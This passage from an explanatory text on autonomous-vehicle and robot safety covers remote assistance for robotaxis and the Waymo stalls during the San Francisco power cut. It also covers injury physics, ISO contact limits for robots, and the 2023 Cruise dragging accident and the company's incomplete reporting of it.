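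Better automation makes human takeover harder because drivers get less practice. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year in a car that needs help every 100 km takes over 150 times a year. If the car improves until it needs help only once in 100,000 km, the driver takes over about once in seven years, probably in a situation too strange for very good software. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that many operators of autonomous systems could keep up their skills and certificates as airline pilots do.

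Even people who are paid to watch an automated system can become inattentive. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the safety driver was looking at her phone until about a second before it.

An attentive person can also take over when they shouldn't. If a car slows for a child it has detected behind a parked van, a driver who can't see the child may press the accelerator. Hawkins and colleagues call this an unsafe override. They also warn of confusion over whether the person or the machine is in control. To prevent that, the car could keep control until the driver takes a deliberate action, such as holding the wheel and pressing a button, and could then confirm the change.

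### Advising a car and driving it

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator employs people who help remotely. Usually they only advise. The car sends a question, such as whether it may use a lane that looks blocked, and someone checks its camera images and answers. The car continues to control its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, the person controls the car directly.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that nearly all the companies said their staff only advise, but that Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo told Markey that some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but that they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends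 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) travels 1.3 m between sending an image and receiving a command based on it. At 90 km/h it would travel 7.5 m. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no comparable limit for advice. Two companies reported worst cases above 300 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. For a stationary car that needs advice, even a half-second delay is trivial compared with the time it may wait for a free operator.

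Bad advice is a more serious risk, because a car asks for help when its software can't judge the situation and is therefore least able to recognise a wrong answer. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the NTSB found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information.

The connection can fail too. Several companies said their cars would then typically pull over, which works only if a car can find a place to stop and reach it without help. A network fault can also cut off every car in an area. In August 2023, about ten cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed mobile network congestion from a music festival.

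### How many operators a fleet needs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its remote workforce was overseas. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. The best public clue is from 2023, when Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

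The average number of busy operators is:

busy operators = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 operators are busy at any time. Each car is then receiving help 1.7 per cent of the time, slightly below Cruise's range. A company might employ 25 operators to cover busier moments, but if an event causes every car to need a minute of help every ten minutes, it needs 100.

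With only 25 operators, most of the fleet soon comes to a halt. They can answer 25 cars a minute. If each answered car drives for nine minutes before it needs help again, only 225 cars are driving at any time, 25 are getting help and the other 750 are waiting, for 30 minutes each. The company has several ways to respond:

| Operators | Each car needs help | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
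| 25 | Every hour | About 983 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 25 | Every 10 minutes | 225 | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | Every 10 minutes | 450 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | Every 10 minutes | 900 | None | None |
| 25 | Every 40 minutes | 975 | None | None |

The last four rows assume evenly spaced requests. In practice requests come in bunches, so some cars would have to wait even in the last two rows. Doubling the staff in an emergency still leaves half the fleet stationary. Cutting the software's request rate to a quarter achieves as much as quadrupling the staff, and it works immediately. The original plan was weak because it treated the cars' requests as independent, when one event can cause them all, just as a single cause can make two safety channels fail together.

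### The San Francisco power cut

This happened on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars operated fairly well early on, and the overload built up towards evening.

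The most detailed account of the consequences is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities regulator that includes figures Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, for a total of at least 53 hours. In 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo later counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two cars moved by first responders. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

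At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked an emergency vehicle on its way to a working fire, even though the city had already sent the companies two messages to avoid the area. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A Waymo also delayed a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

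Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't remove cars that are already stuck, and cars that can still drive have to cross the same dark junctions to return to their depots. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right for the individual car, since asking for confirmation at a dark junction is sensible. The mistake was to keep a rule that suited a small fleet after the fleet had grown. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline during another emergency, totalling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

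Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars needn't contact remote staff at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would cause different problems. A fleet-wide message is also a new shared dependency, because a wrong one would reach every car.

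A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. This requirement addresses the 53-minute call but might not have helped the ambulance, because the city had already asked for that car to be moved and was waiting for someone to come and do it.

### Pausing before a storm

The flood of 18 November 2026, when a Waymo blocked Oak Street, shows the limits of reducing the number of cars on the road. Waymo had tracked the storm and made such a reduction before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), a register compiled from press reports. A second car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several had caused traffic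 jams. With fewer cars running, fewer can get stuck, but each stuck car still blocks a whole lane.

Five days later Waymo stopped the Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reported that Waymo had also paused service in Texas in May ahead of forecast storms.

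An early pause avoids nearly all the problems of the power cut, because the cars are in their depots before anyone needs the road. But the company has to start early enough. If 800 cars are out and the depots can take in 10 a minute, the last one gets home 80 minutes after the order, even with no traffic. The drawback is that some forecasts are wrong, and passengers then have to travel another way needlessly. They may be less safe in cars driven by people, given Waymo's crash record. This objection was weaker on 23 November, because the city was asking people to avoid unnecessary journeys.

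Restarting a fleet needs similar care. If 1,000 parked cars each need a one-minute check before they set off, 25 operators take 40 minutes to clear them. Releasing the cars 25 at a time takes just as long, but the cars wait in a depot instead of in traffic.

### One defect in every car

The freeway cases that month had a different shared cause, the driving software. On 6 November, the day after three Waymos entered the closure on US 101, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three more closed-lane incidents happened on 9 November. California's ban came two days later, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

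On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

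Shared software therefore has an advantage, because a company can correct a whole fleet in days, while human drivers have to learn one at a time. But an update may not fix the problem, as the repeated freeway incidents show. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymos that had passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Ordinary driving would provide that evidence slowly. Rivers reports 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or one every 3.6 days. By the 3/n rule, the full fleet would need about 11 days without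 an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and a tenth of the fleet would need about 109 days. These estimates are optimistic because the incidents came in clusters. Staged closures on a test track would provide evidence faster, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Is a stopped fleet safe?

There is a reasonable case that stopping is a safe fallback. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and Waymo said its cars crossed the 7,000 junctions where traffic lights were out without incident. The company told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's records don't contradict this. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours and identified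 three in which Waymos got in the way. The power cut would have caused gridlock even without robotaxis, and the city says it can't easily separate the effects of the two.

But a stopped fleet moves the risk onto other people. A patient in cardiac arrest loses roughly 7 to 10 per cent of their chance of survival with each minute without treatment, so a 40-minute delay could easily be fatal, and crash statistics wouldn't count the death. The risk also came when emergency services were busy, with calls to the fire department 58 per cent above average that day. The city's count is probably too low, because its staff were answering emergencies instead of reporting on the cars. A single car can also obstruct an emergency response, as when a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026.

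I'd put more weight on where the cars stop than on whether they stop.

Where stopped cars end up matters more than how many there are, because one car across a narrow street can block a fire engine, whereas eight hundred in parking spaces would have delayed no ambulances. The most useful protection is therefore a fallback that lets a car get out of the way without an operator. For example, a car that has waited two minutes for an answer could pull over if there is room, or treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross slowly if its sensors show that the way is clear.

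Crossing without confirmation adds some risk of a collision. Suppose it causes one extra crash per 100,000 crossings. Over 7,000 crossings, the expected number of extra crashes is 0.07, and most such crashes would be at low speed, while the company would avoid many of the 1,593 stoppages. The risk could outweigh this benefit at a junction with fast traffic or a blocked view, where it would be better for the car to turn onto another road before reaching the junction.

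Some cars will still get stuck, so other people need a way to move them. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release control to the firefighters. Each step takes time away from the emergency. City officials and Waymo agree that moving stuck cars depends too much on first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A recovery team stationed nearby would help, but it may not get through gridlock.

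### Who may order a halt

The California DMV can restrict a company's permit, as it did for freeways, but that restriction came six days after the incidents on US 101, and three of the closed-lane incidents happened in the meantime. A city can react faster but has little formal power, because state agencies hold most of the authority over robotaxis. During the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed, by his account in Lightsource. Before the November storm, Lurie said Waymo had "agreed" to pause service (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), while the company described the decision as its own.

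Letting the company decide whether to stop its fleet has some merit, because it knows where its cars are, how many have passengers and how long its queue for help is. But the company loses money when its cars stop, and it may not know that an ambulance needs a particular street. A city knows this, but could make things worse by ordering every car to stop at once. Any system that lets an outsider halt a fleet also gives attackers a target.

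One compromise is to require stronger grounds for orders that could do more harm. A city's emergency managers could reasonably have the power to order cars to accept no new passengers and return to the depot, because that order does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. An order to keep out of a few streets is milder still. San Francisco already sends such messages, and its fire and emergency departments want them to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company wouldn't commit to that at a hearing in March 2026. An order to stop immediately, wherever the cars are, should need much stronger grounds, such as evidence that someone has taken control of the fleet.

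The city also wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could simulate a power cut in which every car requests help at once, to measure how long the hotline takes to answer and how long streets stay blocked.

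## Reducing injury in a collision and acting safely afterwards

Even a vehicle with good containment, a good backup and plenty of remote staff can hit someone, as when another driver knocked a man into a Waymo in Dallas. Designers can reduce the harm from such an impact and stop the vehicle from causing more in the minutes that follow.

Impact speed matters most for injury. A car that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h before an impact loses 1 − (30/50)², or 64 per cent, of its kinetic energy. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this takes 0.7 seconds and less than 8 metres.

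### How speed affects the risk of death

Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, estimated the risk from German accidents in which the front of a car hit an adult. With v as the impact speed in km/h, their curve is:

chance of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

The table applies it to a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s², starting at different distances from a pedestrian.

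| Braking starts | Impact speed | Energy left | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 km/h | 100% | 8.3% |
| 4 m before | 41 km/h | 67% | 3.8% |
| 8 m before | 29 km/h | 34% | 1.4% |
| 10 m before | 21 km/h | 17% | 0.6% |

Each metre of braking removes about 8 per cent of the original energy. The risk of death falls fastest at the start, so four metres of braking more than halves it, even though that is far too little to avoid the crash. A braking system that waits another tenth of a second to confirm a detection loses 1.4 m of braking distance.

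American estimates are higher. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety put the risk of death at 10 per cent at 23 mph (37 km/h) and 25 per cent at 32 mph (51 km/h), about three to four times the German figures. The crashes he studied date from the 1990s, so older cars and medical care may explain part of the gap. He also found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph has about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. A speed cap based on average risk may therefore be too high outside a care home.

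Late braking also has to work in the dark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group on emergency braking agreed in November 2026 that night-time pedestrian tests are a priority. The new requirements are due to take effect in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years.

### Softer fronts and outside airbags

The car's energy is only part of the story, because a pedestrian absorbs very little of it. What injures the head is how abruptly it changes speed. Crash testers measure this with the head injury criterion (HIC). For a steady deceleration of a (in multiples of gravity) lasting T seconds:

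HIC = a^2.5 × T

If the head is moving at speed v and stops over a distance s, the criterion is proportional to v⁴/s^1.5. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h therefore cuts the criterion by 87 per cent, which is more than it cuts the energy. Doubling the distance over which the bonnet gives way cuts the criterion by 65 per cent.

UN Regulation 127 requires testers to fire head-shaped weights at the bonnet at 35 km/h. The head injury criterion (HIC) must stay below 1,000 over most of the bonnet and below 1,700 on the rest. If the head slowed at a constant rate, staying below 1,000 would take about 5 cm of free space under the metal. Real bonnets need more because they don't slow the head evenly.

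The base of the windscreen and the pillars beside it are too stiff for this approach, so Volvo covered them with an external airbag on its V40 in 2012. A delivery vehicle with no seats can do more to protect people it hits, since its front doesn't have to protect anyone inside. In January 2022 the American company Nuro announced one with an airbag across its front.

Like any airbag, an external airbag can fail to fire or fire needlessly, and it may cover the sensors that a driverless car needs afterwards. Soft bodywork gives less protection at high speed but works even if the software fails to detect the person.

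### Passengers in unusual seats

Suppose a car hits a wall at 50 km/h and its front crumples by 60 cm. A seat belt lets a passenger move another 30 cm, so they slow down over 90 cm, at an average of 11 times gravity. An unbelted passenger keeps moving at 50 km/h until they hit something inside the car. If that gives way by 10 cm, they slow down at an average of 98 times gravity.

A robotaxi has no driver to insist that passengers wear seat belts. Its operator can prevent the car from setting off until everyone is buckled in, but passengers can still unbuckle during the trip.

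Some robotaxis, such as Zoox's, have two rows of seats facing each other. In a frontal crash, the seat back supports passengers who face backwards, while those opposite depend on their belts and airbags. The reverse is true in a rear-end crash, so one row is less well protected in either case. Loose luggage can also fly from one row to the other.

In a collision, a passenger in a reclined seat can slide under the lap belt, which then presses into the abdomen instead of the pelvis. The simplest remedy is a seat that won't recline while the car is moving.

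Safety rules have been only partly updated for autonomous vehicles. In 2022 NHTSA amended its standards so that a seat in the traditional driver's position must protect its occupant as a passenger seat does, but it wrote the rule mainly for ordinary forward-facing front seats.

### Drone parachutes

Ignoring air resistance, a 4 kg drone that falls from 100 m hits the ground with 3,900 joules of kinetic energy. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s reduces this to 50 joules. Under American rules for flying over people, a drone may cause no more injury than a rigid object that transfers 15 joules, or 34 joules for another category of drone. European rules for one class of small drones allow up to 80 joules to be transferred to the head. A drone that bends or breaks on impact transfers less than its full energy, so the manufacturer has to measure the transfer in a test.

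A parachute also needs enough height to open and slow the drone. If it takes 1.5 seconds to open, the drone falls 11 m in that time. Suppose opening the parachute and slowing the drone takes 25 m in all. From a lower height, the drone lands before the parachute has fully slowed it, and from 10 m it would hit the ground with about 390 joules of energy before the parachute opened. An operator who relies on a parachute may therefore reduce the risk by flying higher, although this also widens the area over which the drone can drift.

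The trigger should be separate from the flight controller, for the same reason that a flight termination system should be. It also has to stop the motors first, because spinning propellers can cut or tangle the lines.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

Robots that work beside people sometimes touch them in normal operation, so engineers need to know how much contact is acceptable. ISO published limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and moved its content into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The pressure limits are based on the onset of pain, which 100 adult volunteers signalled in experiments and which comes well before injury.

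The limits distinguish lasting contact, such as a hand trapped against a table, from brief contact of under half a second, after which the body part can move away. These are some of them:

| Body part | Force, lasting contact | Pressure, lasting contact | Force, brief contact | Top speed of example arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N | 0.67 m/s |
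| Back of the weaker hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² | 260 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No value; avoid contact | – |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 14 kg. A robot must meet both the force and pressure limits. If it presses on a hand with 140 N through a corner of half a square centimetre, the force is acceptable but the pressure is 280 N/cm², well over the limit. Rounded edges and padding solve this without slowing the robot.

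The last column comes from treating the body part as a spring. If k is its stiffness and F the force limit, it can absorb F²/(2k) of energy. Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives:

top speed = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/body mass + 1/robot mass)

The robot mass is half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of its load. The example arm has 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load, so its robot mass is 15 kg. The arm can touch a hand at a higher speed than a chest because a free hand weighs little and moves away.

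To check a real robot, a tester fixes a force sensor in its path. A spring behind the sensor imitates the stiffness of the body part, a rubber pad imitates flesh, and a pressure-sensitive film shows where the force concentrates. The robot then runs into the sensor at working speed with its heaviest payload, and the tester compares the peak force and pressure with the limits.

Gearing that held the hospital robot to walking pace may well prevent deaths, but the same arithmetic shows that it doesn't prevent pain and may not prevent broken bones. ISO wrote these force limits for industrial arms, but they are a useful guide for other machines. An 80 kg robot with a hard front that hits a shin at 1.4 m/s exerts about 2,100 N, eight times the limit for brief contact. To stay within that limit, the robot would have to slow to 0.17 m/s or carry at least 15 cm of padding that gives way at a steady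 force.

The limits also have gaps. Children didn't take part in the experiments, and a robot holding a scalpel can do serious damage with very little force.

### Legal duties when a crash is unavoidable

Under the draft UN global regulation quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, when a collision is unavoidable, the driving system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This clause probably survived into the adopted rules, since the late changes that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the parallel Regulation 185 concern other matters, such as fallback and data recording. The clause only requires the system to try to reduce severity, and the regulation sets no minimum reduction in speed.

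EU law imposes a similar duty and also limits how the vehicle may choose between people. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a vehicle facing an unavoidable choice between risks to human life must not weight them by personal characteristics. The vehicle also must not put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside. The ban on weighting by personal characteristics closely follows a German law of 2021.

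The regulation also calls for manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is compatible with the ban if vulnerability refers to someone's situation, such as being on foot instead of inside a car. A car may also slow down earlier near a child, since this relies on a prediction that the child might run into the road. But it may not steer towards an older person to spare a younger one. The regulation doesn't address whether the car may steer towards one person to spare three.

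Such choices should be rare. With less than a second left, the car probably can't tell anyone's age, and swerving uses tyre grip that the car needs for braking. Braking hard in its own lane usually reduces harm to everyone.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk against a red light at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco and paused in the road. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

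The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had responded, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. It found that the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the crash, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

The Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (about 30 km/h), Smart Cities Dive reported. The German curve gives a 1.5 per cent chance of death at that speed. Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car had "braked aggressively". Exponent found that it had slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before impact, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Both accounts can be true, because braking hard for a tenth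 of a second reduces speed by less than 2 mph.

The worst mistake came after the impact, when Cruise's collision detection subsystem misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. The subsystem selected the car's response to a crash based on the type of impact, its apparent severity and who else was involved. In many cases it moved the car out of traffic, and in others it kept the car still.

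According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that three errors led to the decision: the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and determined its own position incorrectly.

Remote staff couldn't have acted in time to prevent the dragging. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote assistant recalled seeing and hearing the impact, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either of them to confirm this.

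Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, if each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet could have one such collision about every three and a half months to three years.

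### Stay still or pull over?

Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, because a car left in its lane may cause another crash. The flaw in Cruise's design was that a single classification determined whether the car stayed still or pulled over, even though moving by mistake can kill someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily.

Under the invented crash rates used earlier for choosing a stopping place, a car standing in a motorway lane is hit 5 times per million seconds, so waiting two minutes for someone to check the cameras carries a 6 in 10,000 risk of being hit. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, the car should wait whenever the chance that somebody is underneath is higher than that. The chance is much higher when a pedestrian the car has been tracking disappears at the moment of impact.

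An autonomous car should stay still after touching a person, or after losing track of one, until a sensor or a human has confirmed that the space under and around it is clear. The rule needs exceptions for a car on a railway crossing, in rising water or on fire. Cameras that cover the ground beside the wheels would shorten the wait, but the rule works without them.

EU law doesn't clearly require this. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill in the safest possible place. It can't resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe operational state.

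Cruise's car stopped and then attempted a similar manoeuvre. A lawyer could argue that the car had reached a minimal risk condition when it first stopped and had no reason to move, but a manufacturer could reply that the regulation requires the manoeuvre as well as the stop. The confirmation wouldn't settle this either, because it applies to resuming normal operation and concerns the state of the vehicle, so a car could pass every self-check with someone under it. An explicit ban on moving until the car or an operator has ruled out contact with a person would close this gap.

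A police officer at the scene of a collision can notice things that the car can't detect. In April 2026 Britain proposed UN guidance on which instructions from road safety agents automated vehicles should be able to follow. GlobalAutoRegs lists moving out of the way and stopping after a collision among the examples.

### Power, doors and rescue

Once the car has stopped, it should cut power to its motors. An electric car typically disconnects its high-voltage battery when its airbags fire, but hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set them off, so contact with a person needs to trigger the cutoff separately. If Cruise's car had locked out its motors when it first stopped, it couldn't have driven on after misreading the impact.

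The low-voltage supply has to stay on because the hazard lights, door locks, cameras and phone link depend on it. Disconnecting a battery doesn't drain it, and the NTSB warned in 2020 that energy left in damaged batteries can shock rescuers or start a new fire after they put out the first.

After a collision, passengers need a way out. EU law requires automatic doors to unlock in an emergency when it is safe, and passengers must be able to leave a stationary vehicle through the doors or an emergency exit. The safety condition matters on a motorway, where a door may open into fast traffic. In a flood or a fire, staying inside is usually more dangerous, so the car also needs a manual release that works without power and that someone unfamiliar with the car can find in the dark.

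If the design relies on a remote operator, EU law also requires an audiovisual link for passengers, cameras covering the inside and surroundings of the vehicle, and a way to open powered doors remotely. The link and cameras help the operator find out who is hurt. All three are useless if the crash or a network fault has cut the connection, which is another reason for the manual release.

Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to call emergency services automatically after a serious crash. The airbag sensors usually trigger the call, so hitting a pedestrian may not set it off. In San Francisco, emergency dispatchers learned of the Cruise accident about two minutes after it happened. But on an empty road at night there may be no witnesses, so an autonomous car should make the call whenever it hits a person.

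Rescuers lifting a car off someone must know that it won't move. EU law requires an operating manual with instructions for public authorities in case of failure, but firefighters shouldn't have to search a manual while someone is trapped. They need a shut-off they can reach from outside the car and a clear sign that it has worked. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the UN rules require vehicles to support remote termination and to stay off until someone restores authorisation. A remote shut-off is a useful addition, but it depends on a working network and on someone answering the rescuers' call.

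EU law allows manual driving at up to 6 km/h to move the car after a collision. A person standing within 10 m and in sight of the car may do this by remote control.

Cutting the power to a robot arm can trap people as well as protect them. If the arm has pinned someone against a wall, its brakes lock when the power goes off and hold the person there. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without drive power, and the people who work beside the arm should practise moving it this way.

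Revoking a software agent's passwords and access is the equivalent of isolating the power. The agent shouldn't repair the damage until a person has copied the logs, because a mistake during the repair could destroy evidence of the original error.

### What the vehicle records

Investigators can only correct an error like Cruise's if they can reconstruct it. EU law requires the driving system to record these events:

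| Subject | Recorded events |
|---|---|
| Control | Switching the driving system on, restarting it or switching it off |
| Remote help | A request to a remote operator, and the operator's request or input |
| Danger | Start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, a trigger of the crash recorder |
| Fallback | Start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, and reaching the minimal risk condition |
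| Faults | A failure of the driving system or of the vehicle |
| Lanes | Start, end or abandonment of a lane change, and start and end of a deliberate lane crossing |

Each entry includes the date, time, position and software version, and where appropriate the reason for the event. The data must survive impacts as severe as those in standard crash tests, remain readable if the main power supply fails, and be protected against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The UN rules also require a data storage system, and UN News reported that its records must be available for oversight.

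For the Cruise accident, such a log would show a detected collision followed by the start of a manoeuvre, which is enough for investigators to ask why the car moved after the collision. It would show little about the dragging itself, because times need to be accurate only to one second and a satellite position can be wrong by several metres, about as far as the car dragged the woman. The list also does not require video or a record of where the software located the pedestrian. The log covers only collisions the system detects, so it may contain nothing if the car runs over someone without detecting it.

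Cruise had much better data than this but was slow to use it. It had a 14-second video within minutes. Police let the company take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the video. The full 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2.14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise got a notification until 6.28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

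Even earlier, a contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and had photographed the trail. The photographs were in Cruise's database by 2.23 a.m. Meanwhile, senior managers were concentrating on news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had that night abandoned its written plan for serious incidents because following it took too much manual work.

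### Reporting the accident

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials that day. It planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and didn't mention the dragging unprompted in its initial meetings. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly.

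On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. The chief executive later resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and couldn't establish which video the DMV saw. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted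 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

NHTSA's current rules make it harder for a company to delay reporting a crash until it is certain. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the duty to report starts when a company learns of an alleged crash from any source, even a news story it hasn't verified. For a driverless vehicle, the company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The company reports lesser crashes with property damage monthly, except for some minor ones in which another vehicle hit the driverless one.

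Companies can now take longer to update their accident reports. After the 2023 accident, Cruise filed reports at one, ten and 30 days, and described the dragging in the last. Under the present rules, new information is due on the 15th of the following month, so a company that discovers on 1 November that its car dragged someone has until 15 December to update its report. NHTSA changed the rules to reduce paperwork, which it now estimates at 19,208 hours a year across all companies. A shorter deadline for new facts about an injury would add little to that total.

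NHTSA doesn't require reports of near misses, again because of the burden. If a car stops just short of a fallen pedestrian and then tries to pull over, the company doesn't have to report it as long as the car doesn't touch anyone, although the fault is the same as if it had. The UN rules are broader. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must also report events such as emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain, with follow-up reports within 30 days where required.

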